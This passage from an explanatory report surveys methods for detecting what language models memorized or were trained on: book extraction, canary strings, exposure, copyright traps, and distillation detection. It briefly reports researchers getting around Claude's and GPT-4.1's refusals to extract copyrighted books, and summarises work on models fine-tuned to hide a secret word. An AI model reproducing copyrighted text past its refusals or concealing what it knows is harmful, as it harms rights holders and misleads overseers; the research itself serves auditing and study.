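The other check used four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed the threshold of one in a thousand. The most probable remaining passage had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of appearing, so the threshold was extremely cautious for this book. The test used about 62,000 windows, but they overlap heavily and come from one novel, so they aren't 62,000 independent controls.

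*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) warns that it is often hard to be certain a text was absent from a model's training data, even for researchers who know some of what was in it. A book published after training may still contain passages the model was trained on, such as quotations from older works or reprints of the author's earlier articles.

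### Matching a book with a later one

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues refined the second check by matching authors. They paired each of four books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on with a later book by the same author. They removed passages from the later book that they could trace to an older source, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold for the earlier book.

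The resulting thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. The last column of the table shows how much of each book still counted as memorized when the threshold was 100,000 times as high.

| Book in the training data | Later book | Above the threshold | Above the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
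| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In the fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one window passed its threshold, although the model had trained on that book too.

The small drop between the last two columns is reassuring because each threshold depends on a single passage in one control book, and another novel by the same author might contain a more predictable passage. This dependence is also why the method has no stated false-positive rate, unlike the test on Wikipedia passages.

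A passage can count as memorized here even if nobody is likely ever to see the model produce it. At a probability of $10^{-21}$, a user would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of getting the passage once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word. An auditor can also use the improbable passages to learn what a model trained on, but only with access to the model's probabilities.

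### Books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) relied on much longer matches in *Extracting books from production language models*, which tested four commercial models whose probabilities and training data they couldn't see. They gave each model the opening sentence or two of a book and no other text from it, asked the model to continue exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get around refusals by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

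A model copying from memory may drop a word or change punctuation, which breaks one long match into several short ones. To allow for this, Ahmed and colleagues joined matching runs separated by no more than two words and discarded any block with fewer than 20 matching words. They then joined the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and kept only those with at least 100 matching words. Their score is the number of matching words in these blocks divided by the length of the book.

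For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the scores were 95.8% for Claude, 76.8% for Gemini, 70.3% for Grok and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score doesn't show how much it had memorized. Ahmed and colleagues tested 13 books, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. They mainly report the best run for each model and book, so the scores don't show what a typical attempt would recover. The best runs are still strong evidence of memorization, because trying several settings would hardly help a model guess thousands of words of a novel.

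### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a more contested claim about production models in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, giving the finished models extra training in expanding plot summaries into passages of prose. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not part of this extra training, and report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single runs of more than 460 words.

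The two results rest on different measurements. A 460-word run is one continuous match in one output. The 85–90% is a measure called book memorization coverage, which the researchers calculate as follows:

1. Divide the book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words.
2. Have GPT-4o summarize the plot of each excerpt.
3. Have the fine-tuned model write a passage from each summary, 100 times.
4. Find every run of at least five words that an output shares with any part of the book.
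5. Remove any five-word overlap with the prompt, and keep what remains only if it is still at least five words long.
6. Divide the number of words in the book that fall within at least one remaining match by the total number of words.

In his September 2026 note, Cooper points out that a book with 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 outputs, which together would be about 100 times the length of the book. A five-word phrase counts in full even if only one output contains it. If the book uses the phrase six times, all six places count.

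Cooper mainly objects that five words are too few to rule out coincidence. The program splits words at punctuation, so "don't" counts as two of the five. He also found 24 combinations of book and model with coverage of 20% to 51% in which no output shared more than 20 consecutive words with the excerpt it was supposed to recreate. The coverage measure searches the whole book, so some outputs may have longer matches with other excerpts, but short matches probably account for much of the coverage in those cases.

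He also argues that the summaries may supply the wording. They are about half as long as the excerpts and follow the same order of events. In an example Cooper made up, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam, and their decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which is also in the book. The summary and the sentence never share five words in a row, so step 5 removes nothing and all eight words count as memorized.

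Running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training would show how much these problems matter. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues did not do this, but they ran several other controls. In one, GPT-4o was given plot summaries before fine-tuning. It averaged only 7.36% coverage, and its longest run was 26 words, so the summaries alone didn't lead that model to reproduce most of a book.

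Fine-tuning might have taught the models the test author's style. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 32 other authors. Coverage still exceeded 80% for some books. They got similar results with five randomly chosen pairs of authors, and when they fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels and tested on *The Handmaid's Tale*. These controls make style an unlikely explanation, but the prompts still contained detailed summaries of the passages being tested.

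As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned models on synthetic stories, which they say produced "near-zero extraction". Cooper disputes this because he reads their results as showing that GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* roughly tripled, from 6.3% before fine-tuning to 19.4% after it, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. Gemini and DeepSeek reached 28.2% and 20.3%, though with some runs longer than 60 words. Cooper argues that 19.4% can't count as near zero in the control if the same score in the main experiment would count as nearly a fifth of a book.

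The models had probably trained on *The Handmaid's Tale*, so some of the matches behind the 19.4% may come from memory, and the figure isn't a false-positive rate. Only a book the models hadn't seen would show how much coverage the procedure produces without memorization. If unseen books scored 20%, a score of 85% would still be strong evidence that a model had memorized much of a book, but a score of 25% would be very weak evidence.

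The three models could reproduce largely the same books and passages. This supports memorization, but it would also happen if some passages were easier to guess from their summaries. The rank correlation of 0.70 between a book's popularity and its coverage is stronger evidence, because popular books have more copies and quotations online for a model to memorize, and their five-word phrases aren't necessarily easier to guess.

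Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction, because a model couldn't assemble hundreds of exact words from a summary. The study therefore shows that the models had memorized long passages from some of the books, but not that they had memorized 85–90% of any book. The project page for *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* highlights the matching words in each book and underlines the longest run in each excerpt, so readers can see how the coverage is distributed.

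Cooper has a stake in the dispute, since he co-wrote the earlier book studies and helped develop the standards he is defending, but anyone can check his objections about match length and missing controls against the published method. He says he went public because people considering copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the paper. The conference abstract of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which predates his note, repeats both the 85–90% figure and the description of the synthetic control as near zero.

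### Did the model see this exact text?

Even a 460-word match doesn't show which source the model learned the passage from. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched two huge collections of web text for the longest runs they had extracted. About 90% of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% were missing when the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation. They see the missing runs as circumstantial evidence that the models trained on complete pirated books, and 80 of the 81 books appear in known pirate collections. But most of the long runs were also on the web in nearly the same form, so a model could have learned them there.

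The retraining experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that a model may not need to train on an exact copy of a passage to complete it. Besides deleting exact copies, they tried a much stricter filter that deleted any 50-token stretch of training data sharing at least five consecutive tokens with a passage they wanted to remove. This reduced the share of those passages that a retrained model could complete from about 40% to about 1%.

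The passages that survived the strict filter were mostly predictable patterns. Under weaker filters, the model could also complete famous quotations. The researchers searched the original training data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of all of them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which ran the same experiment on another model, found that many of the passages its model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which often exist in many slightly different versions.

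These tests are also easier than the usual extraction test. In the main experiments, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues gave the model 25 tokens and asked for the next 25, or about 18 words. A test this short makes predictable completions more common, but that doesn't explain the near-duplicates.

A developer could exploit the same weakness. The researchers took three texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a blog post about a quantum computing chip, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on the damaged copies of one text, even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could complete the original word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters often worked too, because it changes how software splits the text into tokens. A search of the training data for shared runs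 of tokens would have missed these copies.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues conclude that shared n-grams are a poor way to define what a model trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object to using results like these as evidence against extraction. They argue that near-duplicates should count as training data, so a model that completes a famous quotation after exact copies are removed from its training data has still memorized it. The two groups disagree more about what counts as training on a text than about the facts. Neither suggests that the models composed long, distinctive passages without having seen something similar.

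Finding no exact copy of a document in the training data doesn't show that the model never learned its wording. Extracting a long passage is good evidence that the model trained on that wording, but not necessarily on the document in question. Suppose a model reproduces three paragraphs of a confidential memo, and a newspaper has published the same three paragraphs. The match doesn't show whether the model trained on the memo or the newspaper. Extracting a fourth paragraph that the newspaper left out would be much better evidence that the model trained on the memo.

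## Planted strings as a test for leaked secrets

Before sharing a memo, its owner can add a canary, a string that exists nowhere else. An AI that later outputs the string has almost certainly been exposed to a copy of the memo. This test works even if newspapers have printed every paragraph of the original text.

With ordinary wording, an auditor has to use other texts on the same subject to estimate how likely an innocent match is. A random string makes this unnecessary, because the owner knows how many strings it could have been. If there were a million equally likely options, someone who had never seen the chosen one would have a one in a million chance of guessing it. Shared topics, habits and stock phrases don't improve that chance, and the owner can calculate it before anyone looks at the AI's output.

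### The chance of a coincidence

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, work through such a calculation. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently depending on their names. Its canary is 28 symbols long and uses 16 different symbols, ignoring capitals. If every symbol in a text were a random pick from those 16, the probability of finding the canary at any given position would be

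$$16^{-28}\approx1.9\times10^{-34}$$

A trillion characters of such text would contain it $1.9\times10^{-22}$ times on average, so even a search across millions of outputs and secrets should produce no chance matches.

This probability is much too low, however, because most of the canary isn't random. The first 22 symbols are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that had read about the benchmark and knew what canaries usually look like could write those without having seen this one. If the other six are random hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), the model would have about a one in 17 million chance of guessing them, so an exact match is still very strong evidence.

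Morla and colleagues also flag near matches, because a model may reproduce a memorized string with a mistake in it. Their program allows about four changed characters out of 28. A model that wrote the 22 predictable characters would be flagged if it got just two of the last six right, which would happen about 5% of the time with random guesses.

As a negative control, Morla and colleagues ran their program on 528 strings that models had written from prompts without the canary, and it flagged none. The highest similarity score was 0.308, far below the threshold of 0.85, so false positives on such text are probably very rare. The control doesn't test whether a model could guess the canary, because none of the prompts asked for one. An auditor could test guessing by giving the first 22 symbols of the canary to models that finished training before the benchmark existed.

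Morla and colleagues caution that a hit shows exposure but doesn't prove that the model memorized the answers. The canary may have been in the training data, or someone may have pasted it into the prompt. A hit also doesn't show which copy leaked, because the same canary is in the benchmark's public repository and on every item of its private test set. They suggest a hit would point to the private set if the model's developers never had access to the repository, but proving that a developer never collected a public page would be hard. A separate canary for the private set would have avoided this problem.

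### Exposure

A model can learn a canary without ever printing it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure to detect this. They compare the probability that the model gives to the planted string with the probabilities it gives to all the strings they could have planted instead. If $|R|$ is the number of possible strings, and the most probable has rank 1, then

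$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

In one experiment, researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the model gave the planted one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. The exposure was therefore $\log_2 10^9$, or about 30, the highest possible value. But the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0 rather than 2, so someone who asked it to finish the sentence might never have seen the secret.

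A randomly chosen canary that the model never saw has about a one in a thousand chance ($2^{-10}$) of reaching an exposure of at least 10. Exposure therefore gives a false-positive rate, by the same reasoning as the test with shuffled benchmark questions. Like that test, it requires the model's probabilities.

Ranking a billion strings takes a lot of computation, so an auditor would normally use a random sample. With a sample of 1,000 alternatives, the smallest false-positive rate the auditor can demonstrate is about one in a thousand. Carlini and colleagues get around this limit by fitting a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolating. Their estimates can exceed the true maximum, and a very high estimate is reliable only if the curve is accurate.

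They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on millions of users' messages. They planted random phrases in its training data between one and 10,000 times. The rarest phrases left no measurable trace. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10, and their methods for extracting secrets could not recover the phrase. So an auditor who searched only the model's output would have missed it.

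Researchers still use the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants secret codes in fine-tuning data, then checks whether the model outputs a planted code and how that code ranks against others. It checks the ranking too because the ranking can reveal slight memorization that the outputs don't.

### Copyright traps

To trap copiers, mapmakers have sometimes added fictitious streets or towns to their maps, and dictionary publishers have added invented names. A rival map with the same fictitious street is plainly a copy. A language model may train on a text without ever repeating the trap in it, so *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tests whether traps can be detected from a model's probabilities.

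Researchers generated sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted one into each of 7,500 public-domain books, repeating it up to 1,000 times. The books became part of the three trillion tokens used to train CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers then compared the planted sequences with others generated the same way but left out of the training data.

The results are given as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted trap looks more familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unplanted one. Guessing would give 0.5. Traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times reached 0.748. Short and medium-length traps repeated 100 times were not detectable. Among the long traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC was about 0.8 for more surprising text and 0.65 for predictable text.

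Meeus and colleagues call the long traps reliably detectable, but an AUC of 0.748 means that an unplanted trap looks more familiar to the model than a planted one about a quarter of the time. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 8% of the planted traps. An author with a single trap would usually learn nothing, but a publisher with traps in hundreds of books could learn much more, because independently generated traps are one of the few kinds of evidence that an auditor can safely combine by multiplication.

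The traps also take up a lot of space. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap total 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the collection. Few readers would accept that much added text in a novel, so Meeus and colleagues suggest spreading traps across a larger body of text, such as a newspaper's articles, or hiding them on web pages where scrapers will still collect them.

Developers may remove the traps unintentionally, because they often delete repeated passages from training data. Some delete any exact duplicate of 50 tokens or more. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tried to get past such filtering by making each copy slightly different. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each containing ten copies of a 100-token trap.

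| Copies of the trap | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens changed in each | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens changed in each | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Changing four evenly spaced tokens was enough to avoid the 50-token filter, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 0.748, because fine-tuning on 100 books gives the traps far more influence than they would have among three trillion tokens. Shilov and colleagues show that small changes hardly weaken a trap, but they don't show that ten copies would be enough in a large model's main training data.

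### The BIG-bench canary

The best-known canary is a unique hexadecimal string in the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Its original purpose was to help developers recognise those files and leave them out of training. A model that can output the string has trained on at least one document that should have been excluded, unless it found the string by searching the web.

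jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4 could reproduce it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a later blog post, adds Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Coincidence is out of the question for a long random string, but it is less clear what the models had read. Other benchmarks copied the string into their own canaries so that developers' existing filters would catch them too, and people put it in blog posts about testing AI. A model could have learned it from one of those posts without seeing a single BIG-bench question.

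The canary string alone can't support the conclusion in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Dave Orr confirmed that Google uses other methods instead of filtering by canary. A commenter who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini said that Google filters for the benchmark questions themselves. If that filter works, it would remove the questions but keep a blog post that merely quotes the canary, so Gemini could learn the string without seeing the answers.

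jmason.ie reports more direct evidence about GPT-4, which perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 benchmark tasks that testers tried. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had trained on those four tasks, whereas the canary could not show whether it had memorized any.

A model's failure to produce a canary is weak evidence that it never saw the material. A developer who filters out files containing the canary will still keep any copy from which someone has deleted the string. The filter also misses paraphrases, because someone who rewrites a test question has no reason to keep a string of random digits. A made-up fact, like the mapmaker's fictitious street, is more likely to survive rewording. Its owner can still calculate the probability of a chance match if they draw the fact at random from a written list, for example by rolling dice to choose the length of an imaginary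 bridge.

A model may also have learned a secret and then been trained to hide it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They measured how each model's internal activity differed from the original's and used another model to describe the difference in words. For most of the models, these descriptions included the secret word. The method needs access to the internals of both the original and the fine-tuned model, so it is more useful to a developer than to an outsider.

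### Reddit's test post

Planted text can also reveal use during a task. In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine", and three companies that collect data from websites. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses the three companies of collecting Reddit posts from Google's search results, and Perplexity of using what they collected. To test this, Reddit created a post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that was not accessible anywhere else online. Reddit says Perplexity's answer engine produced the post's contents within hours.

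If this account is accurate, the engine probably retrieved the text when someone asked a question rather than learning it in training, because a few hours would be very little time to train a model on the post and release it. Perplexity had told Reddit in 2024 that it was not using Reddit content to train AI models, and this could be true even if it used the test post.

The complaint doesn't quote the post or the questions Reddit asked. If a question contained distinctive words from the post, the engine could have repeated them without finding the post. A random string that appeared only in the post would rule this out. Reddit could also have asked the same questions before publishing the post, as a negative control.

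The text can show that Perplexity obtained the post, but not how. Reddit says the post could only have come from Google's search results, but that depends on whether Reddit's access restrictions worked. Reddit could have tested them with a second post that no search engine could crawl. If Perplexity had produced that post too, it would have had to get it by another route. The complaint also doesn't establish whether Perplexity or one of the other companies collected the post, since all of them could have reached it through Google.

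### The Amazon report

Most secrets contain no canary. Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023) describes one suspected leak. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, an Amazon lawyer told employees in an internal chat channel not to give it confidential information, because their inputs might become training data for a later version. She said she had already seen instances where its output "closely matches existing material".

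Business Insider gives no examples of these instances, and the timing makes it unlikely that employees' chats caused them. OpenAI's help page described ChatGPT as having limited knowledge of events after 2021 and no internet connection. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Update Brings Improved Accuracy*, its knowledge still stopped at 2021 after an update in January 2023. Willison (2024) explains in *Training is not the same as chatting* that models like ChatGPT don't directly learn everything people type into them. Text that an employee entered in December could have reached another user that month only if OpenAI had already trained a new version on it. Amazon material that leaked onto the web before the end of 2021 is a more plausible source, but Business Insider mentions no such leak.

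The similarity also has ordinary explanations. Some employees were asking ChatGPT to improve internal code, and an improved version will naturally resemble the original. Another employee found that ChatGPT could solve several of the company's interview questions, but a competent programmer can do that without having seen the answers. Business Insider's *Amazon employees are already using ChatGPT for software coding* (2023) reports that ChatGPT was very good at answering customers' questions about Amazon's cloud services, and that most of those answers are based on public information. Amazon's internal documents presumably contain much of the same information.

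To establish a leak, Amazon would have needed:

- the complete prompts and outputs, together with the internal documents they resembled
- proof that the documents existed before the outputs, and a search for public pages with the same content
- a plausible route by which the documents could have reached OpenAI before it trained the model
- the number of outputs that employees had compared with internal material, including those that didn't match
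- the results of the same prompts on similar documents that could not have leaked, such as ones written after the training data ended
- a match on details that were not in the prompt and that nobody could have worked out from public information

Asking the chatbot would not have settled the matter. Willison (2023), in *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, recalls that Google's chatbot Bard once told a user that its training data included Gmail. Google denied it, and Willison calls the answer a complete fabrication.

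The lawyer's warning about future versions would have been sensible even if every match was a coincidence, but her message is very weak evidence that ChatGPT had learned Amazon's secrets.

### Short and guessable secrets

Even with full records, a match on a short secret may be weak evidence. If the AI has one guess, all possible answers are equally likely, and a model that knows the secret always reveals it, then the likelihood ratio of a match equals the number of possible answers. The last column of the table assumes that 1% of such secrets have leaked.

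| Secret | Possible answers | Maximum exposure | Probability of a leak after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month of a product launch | 12 | 3.6 | 11% |
| Two-digit number | 100 | 6.6 | 50% |
| Four-digit code | 10,000 | 13.3 | 99% |

An AI that suggests three different launch months has three chances to be right, which cuts the likelihood ratio to 4. Real answers are also seldom equally likely. If most games of a certain kind come out in November, a correct guess of November is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

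Names are harder to judge. The developer whose unannounced character was called "Vantage Tripod" presumably chose words that suited a tower defence game, and a model asked for such a name might favour the same words. Nobody can calculate the chance of a match from the name alone, but an investigator could estimate it by asking models without access to the document to name many such characters. If the developer had instead drawn each word at random from a separate list of 1,000, a model that knew both lists would have had a one in a million chance of guessing the pair.

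Some unmarked secrets contain strings that work almost as well as canaries. Computer-generated passwords, access keys and long account numbers are hard to guess, even for someone who knows the document's subject. Carlini and colleagues extracted credit card numbers from a model they had trained on the Enron emails, though nobody had planted those numbers as a test. An investigator who suspects a leak should therefore look for matches on such strings before comparing the surrounding prose.

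## Comparing models to find copied reasoning

A developer that suspects a rival of training on its model's reasoning can seldom search for a planted string, so it has to compare how the two models write. Training one model on text written by another is called distillation. The model that writes the text, usually by answering questions, is the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student. Companies often distil their own models, and many open models have licences that allow distillation. The teacher's text is forbidden information only if its developer hasn't given permission.

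Reasoning should reveal more about copying than final answers do, partly because it is much longer. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's answers to one set of questions averaged 284 words, or 5,086 with the reasoning included. The answer to a maths problem also leaves little choice of wording, whereas the reasoning is full of false starts, checks and asides, where a student model may pick up its teacher's habits.

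Two models can share such habits for other reasons. Both may have trained on the same textbooks and worked solutions. Their developers may have started from the same open-weight model, which would make the two similar even if neither trained on the other's output. The web also contains a lot of chatbot text, including published collections of chatbots' reasoning. Training on such a collection is still distillation, but the company doing it may never have queried the teacher model. Similar training methods could also produce the same habits. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and checking doubtful steps helps produce them, so two separate training runs could each result in a model that keeps writing "let me reconsider".

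### Distinctive phrases in Claude, GPT and open models

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) compared reasoning by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol with that of six open-weight models on the same 90 problems, 78 in programming and 12 in maths. The open-weight models were Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5, Kimi-K2.6 and Kimi-K3, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

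Models solving the same problem will share many words, so the researchers looked only at phrases that set a model apart:

1. They pooled a model's reasoning and listed every run of one, two or three words that occurred at least ten times.
2. They compared the odds of each phrase in that pool with its odds in a background pool, made from the ordinary reasoning of all six open models.
3. They took the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds and divided it by its uncertainty, so that a phrase with only a few occurrences couldn't rank high by luck.
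4. They kept the 40 highest-scoring phrases and measured how far two models' lists overlapped.

The overlap is the Jaccard coefficient, which Juola used to compare vocabulary. If two lists of 40 phrases share $s$ phrases, the coefficient is $s/(80-s)$, so 15 shared phrases give 15/65, or 0.23.

The background pool removes words that the problems call for. It could also hide copying, because if most of the open models had learned a habit from Claude, that habit would be common in the pool and no longer count as distinctive.

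The researchers also gave each open model the first four words of another model's reasoning, let it continue, and deleted those words before comparing the results. As controls, they supplied no opening, an opening from the model's own earlier reasoning, or one from Kimi-K2.5. The table shows the largest overlaps with Claude and GPT.

| Models compared | No opening | Opening from Kimi-K2.5 | Opening from Claude or GPT |
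|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Kimi-K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Openings from a model's own reasoning made almost no difference. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling showed no comparable overlap even when given Claude's or GPT's opening words, so these openings don't make every model sound like Claude. But an opening from Kimi-K2.5 also moved GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 part of the way towards Claude, so some of the effect doesn't depend on Claude's words. GLM-5.2 reached its full overlap after a single word from Claude. One word can't give a model a new style, so it must have triggered habits that GLM-5.2 already had, wherever they came from.

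The overlap between Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol appeared without intervention, but it consists largely of hedges such as "perhaps" and "likely". The phrases shared with Claude are variations on "hmm let me reconsider" and "let me think about". Because "let me" and "let me think" count as separate phrases, 15 shared phrases may represent only a few habits.

Kimi-K2.5 and Kimi-K2.6 come from the same company and belong to the same series, yet their overlap was at most 0.01 with no opening and 0.13 with one from Kimi-K2.5. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a low score that two models are unrelated, or assume that 0.23 means a closer relationship than 0.13.

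Panfilov and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the models' reasoning apart by short strings of characters. They report the AUC, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Claude's opening words reduced the AUC for GLM-5.2 and Claude from 0.99 to 0.94, so the two were still easy to distinguish. The researchers also did not find that any open model had memorized Claude's reasoning. On a separate set of 30 questions, Kimi-K3 would typically have needed about ten billion attempts to reproduce a particular run of 16 tokens.

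They call their findings suggestive but inconclusive, and write that the analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". Their set of problems was small, their copies of Claude's and GPT's reasoning may contain errors, and they couldn't control how outside services ran the open models.

Another comparison suggests Claude, rather than GPT, as Kimi-K3's teacher. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the developer behind generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other developers, no model got more than 35% right, and the models usually mistook Kimi-K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason, but the models may instead know the three best-known styles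 better. In its ordinary reasoning, Kimi-K3 shared distinctive phrases with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with Claude. Moonshot could have used different teachers for different tasks, but an accuser could also pick whichever comparison supported a claim that it copied Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring how a model changed. Their method needs an earlier version of the suspected student, ideally one that never trained on the suspected teacher's output. It gives both versions text by the teacher and calculates

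$$f=\ell_{\text{earlier}}-\ell_{\text{student}}$$

where $\ell$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each token. A score of 0.1 means that the student finds the teacher's tokens about 10% more probable, on average, than the earlier version did. The auditor repeats this for several possible teachers and picks the one with the highest score. Text that any model finds easy to predict no longer has an advantage, because the earlier version finds it easy too.

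To test the method, Rawat and colleagues distilled 19 small student models themselves, so they knew each one's teacher. Each test had four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| True teacher | Shared n-grams | Student's probabilities alone | Student compared with earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

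Counting shared phrases would have identified the wrong teacher for every student of GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison with the earlier version identified the right teacher every time, and in one experiment it worked after the student had trained on only 32 examples.

The method requires the teacher's reasoning and the student's token probabilities. For seven publicly available students of DeepSeek-R1, it identified the teacher every time when given R1's full reasoning, but never when given only the final answers. Most large commercial developers now hide their models' full reasoning, so outsiders often can't supply it.

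Picking the best of four candidates always selects a model, even if the real teacher isn't on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore added a test that flags distillation only if the top candidate leads by a large enough margin on two sets of questions. They chose the margin using some models and tested it on others. To count false positives, they removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test still flagged another model.

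| Models used to set the margin | True teacher detected | Wrong teacher accused | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included other students of the same teacher | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | unknown |
| Included no students of that teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 2.6 |

The second row is closer to a real investigation, which would have no confirmed students of the suspected teacher. The zero errors in the first row are limited evidence, because a test with a 15% false-positive rate would produce no false positives in 19 cases about one time in twenty. Every model in the experiment had learned from some teacher, so these figures don't show how often the test would flag a model trained without distillation.

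Rawat and colleagues then tested real models whose origins were unknown. When they compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with its preview version from November 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match. R1 came out in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March, so the dates allow for copying. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top of the matches for R1.

The result for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model, shows how easily such rankings could mislead. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, which might suggest that OpenAI had copied DeepSeek and Alibaba. But all three models may have learned from o1, directly or indirectly. Without a suitable earlier version, the researchers had also compared GPT-OSS with GPT-2 XL, a much older model. They call the conclusion highly uncertain, and they treat all three cases as preliminary. (One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the research.)

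### Which questions did the student train on?

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, ask the narrower question of whether a particular problem was in the distillation data. If the problem came from a benchmark, the student may have trained on a teacher's solution to it. The auditor has the problem but usually not the solution, and without the solution can't use a method that scores the complete training text.

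Their method has the student solve the problem, always choosing its most probable next token. Students tend to be more certain when they have trained on a solution. If $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$th token the student writes and $\tau$ is a high reference probability, the score is

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(0,\tau-p_i)^{\alpha}$$

Here $M$ is the number of opening tokens examined, $E$ is how many of them had a probability below $\tau$, and $\alpha$ adjusts the weight of small and large shortfalls. A lower score suggests that the student had seen the problem.

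On S1, a collection of reasoning problems, the method had an AUC of 0.918 for a student based on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, meaning that a training problem scored lower than one left out of training about 92% of the time. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method identified 47% of the training problems, a likelihood ratio of 47. On another collection, Min-K%, a standard method that uses the least probable tokens in the problem itself, barely separated training problems from those left out.

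The problems left out came from the same collection as the training problems, so a difference in subject can't explain the result. But to test another company's model, an auditor would have to find unseen problems of the same kind before choosing a threshold, and would also need the probabilities of the tokens the model writes. A low score doesn't identify the teacher, and a solution written by a person might have the same effect.

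### Models that claim another developer's name

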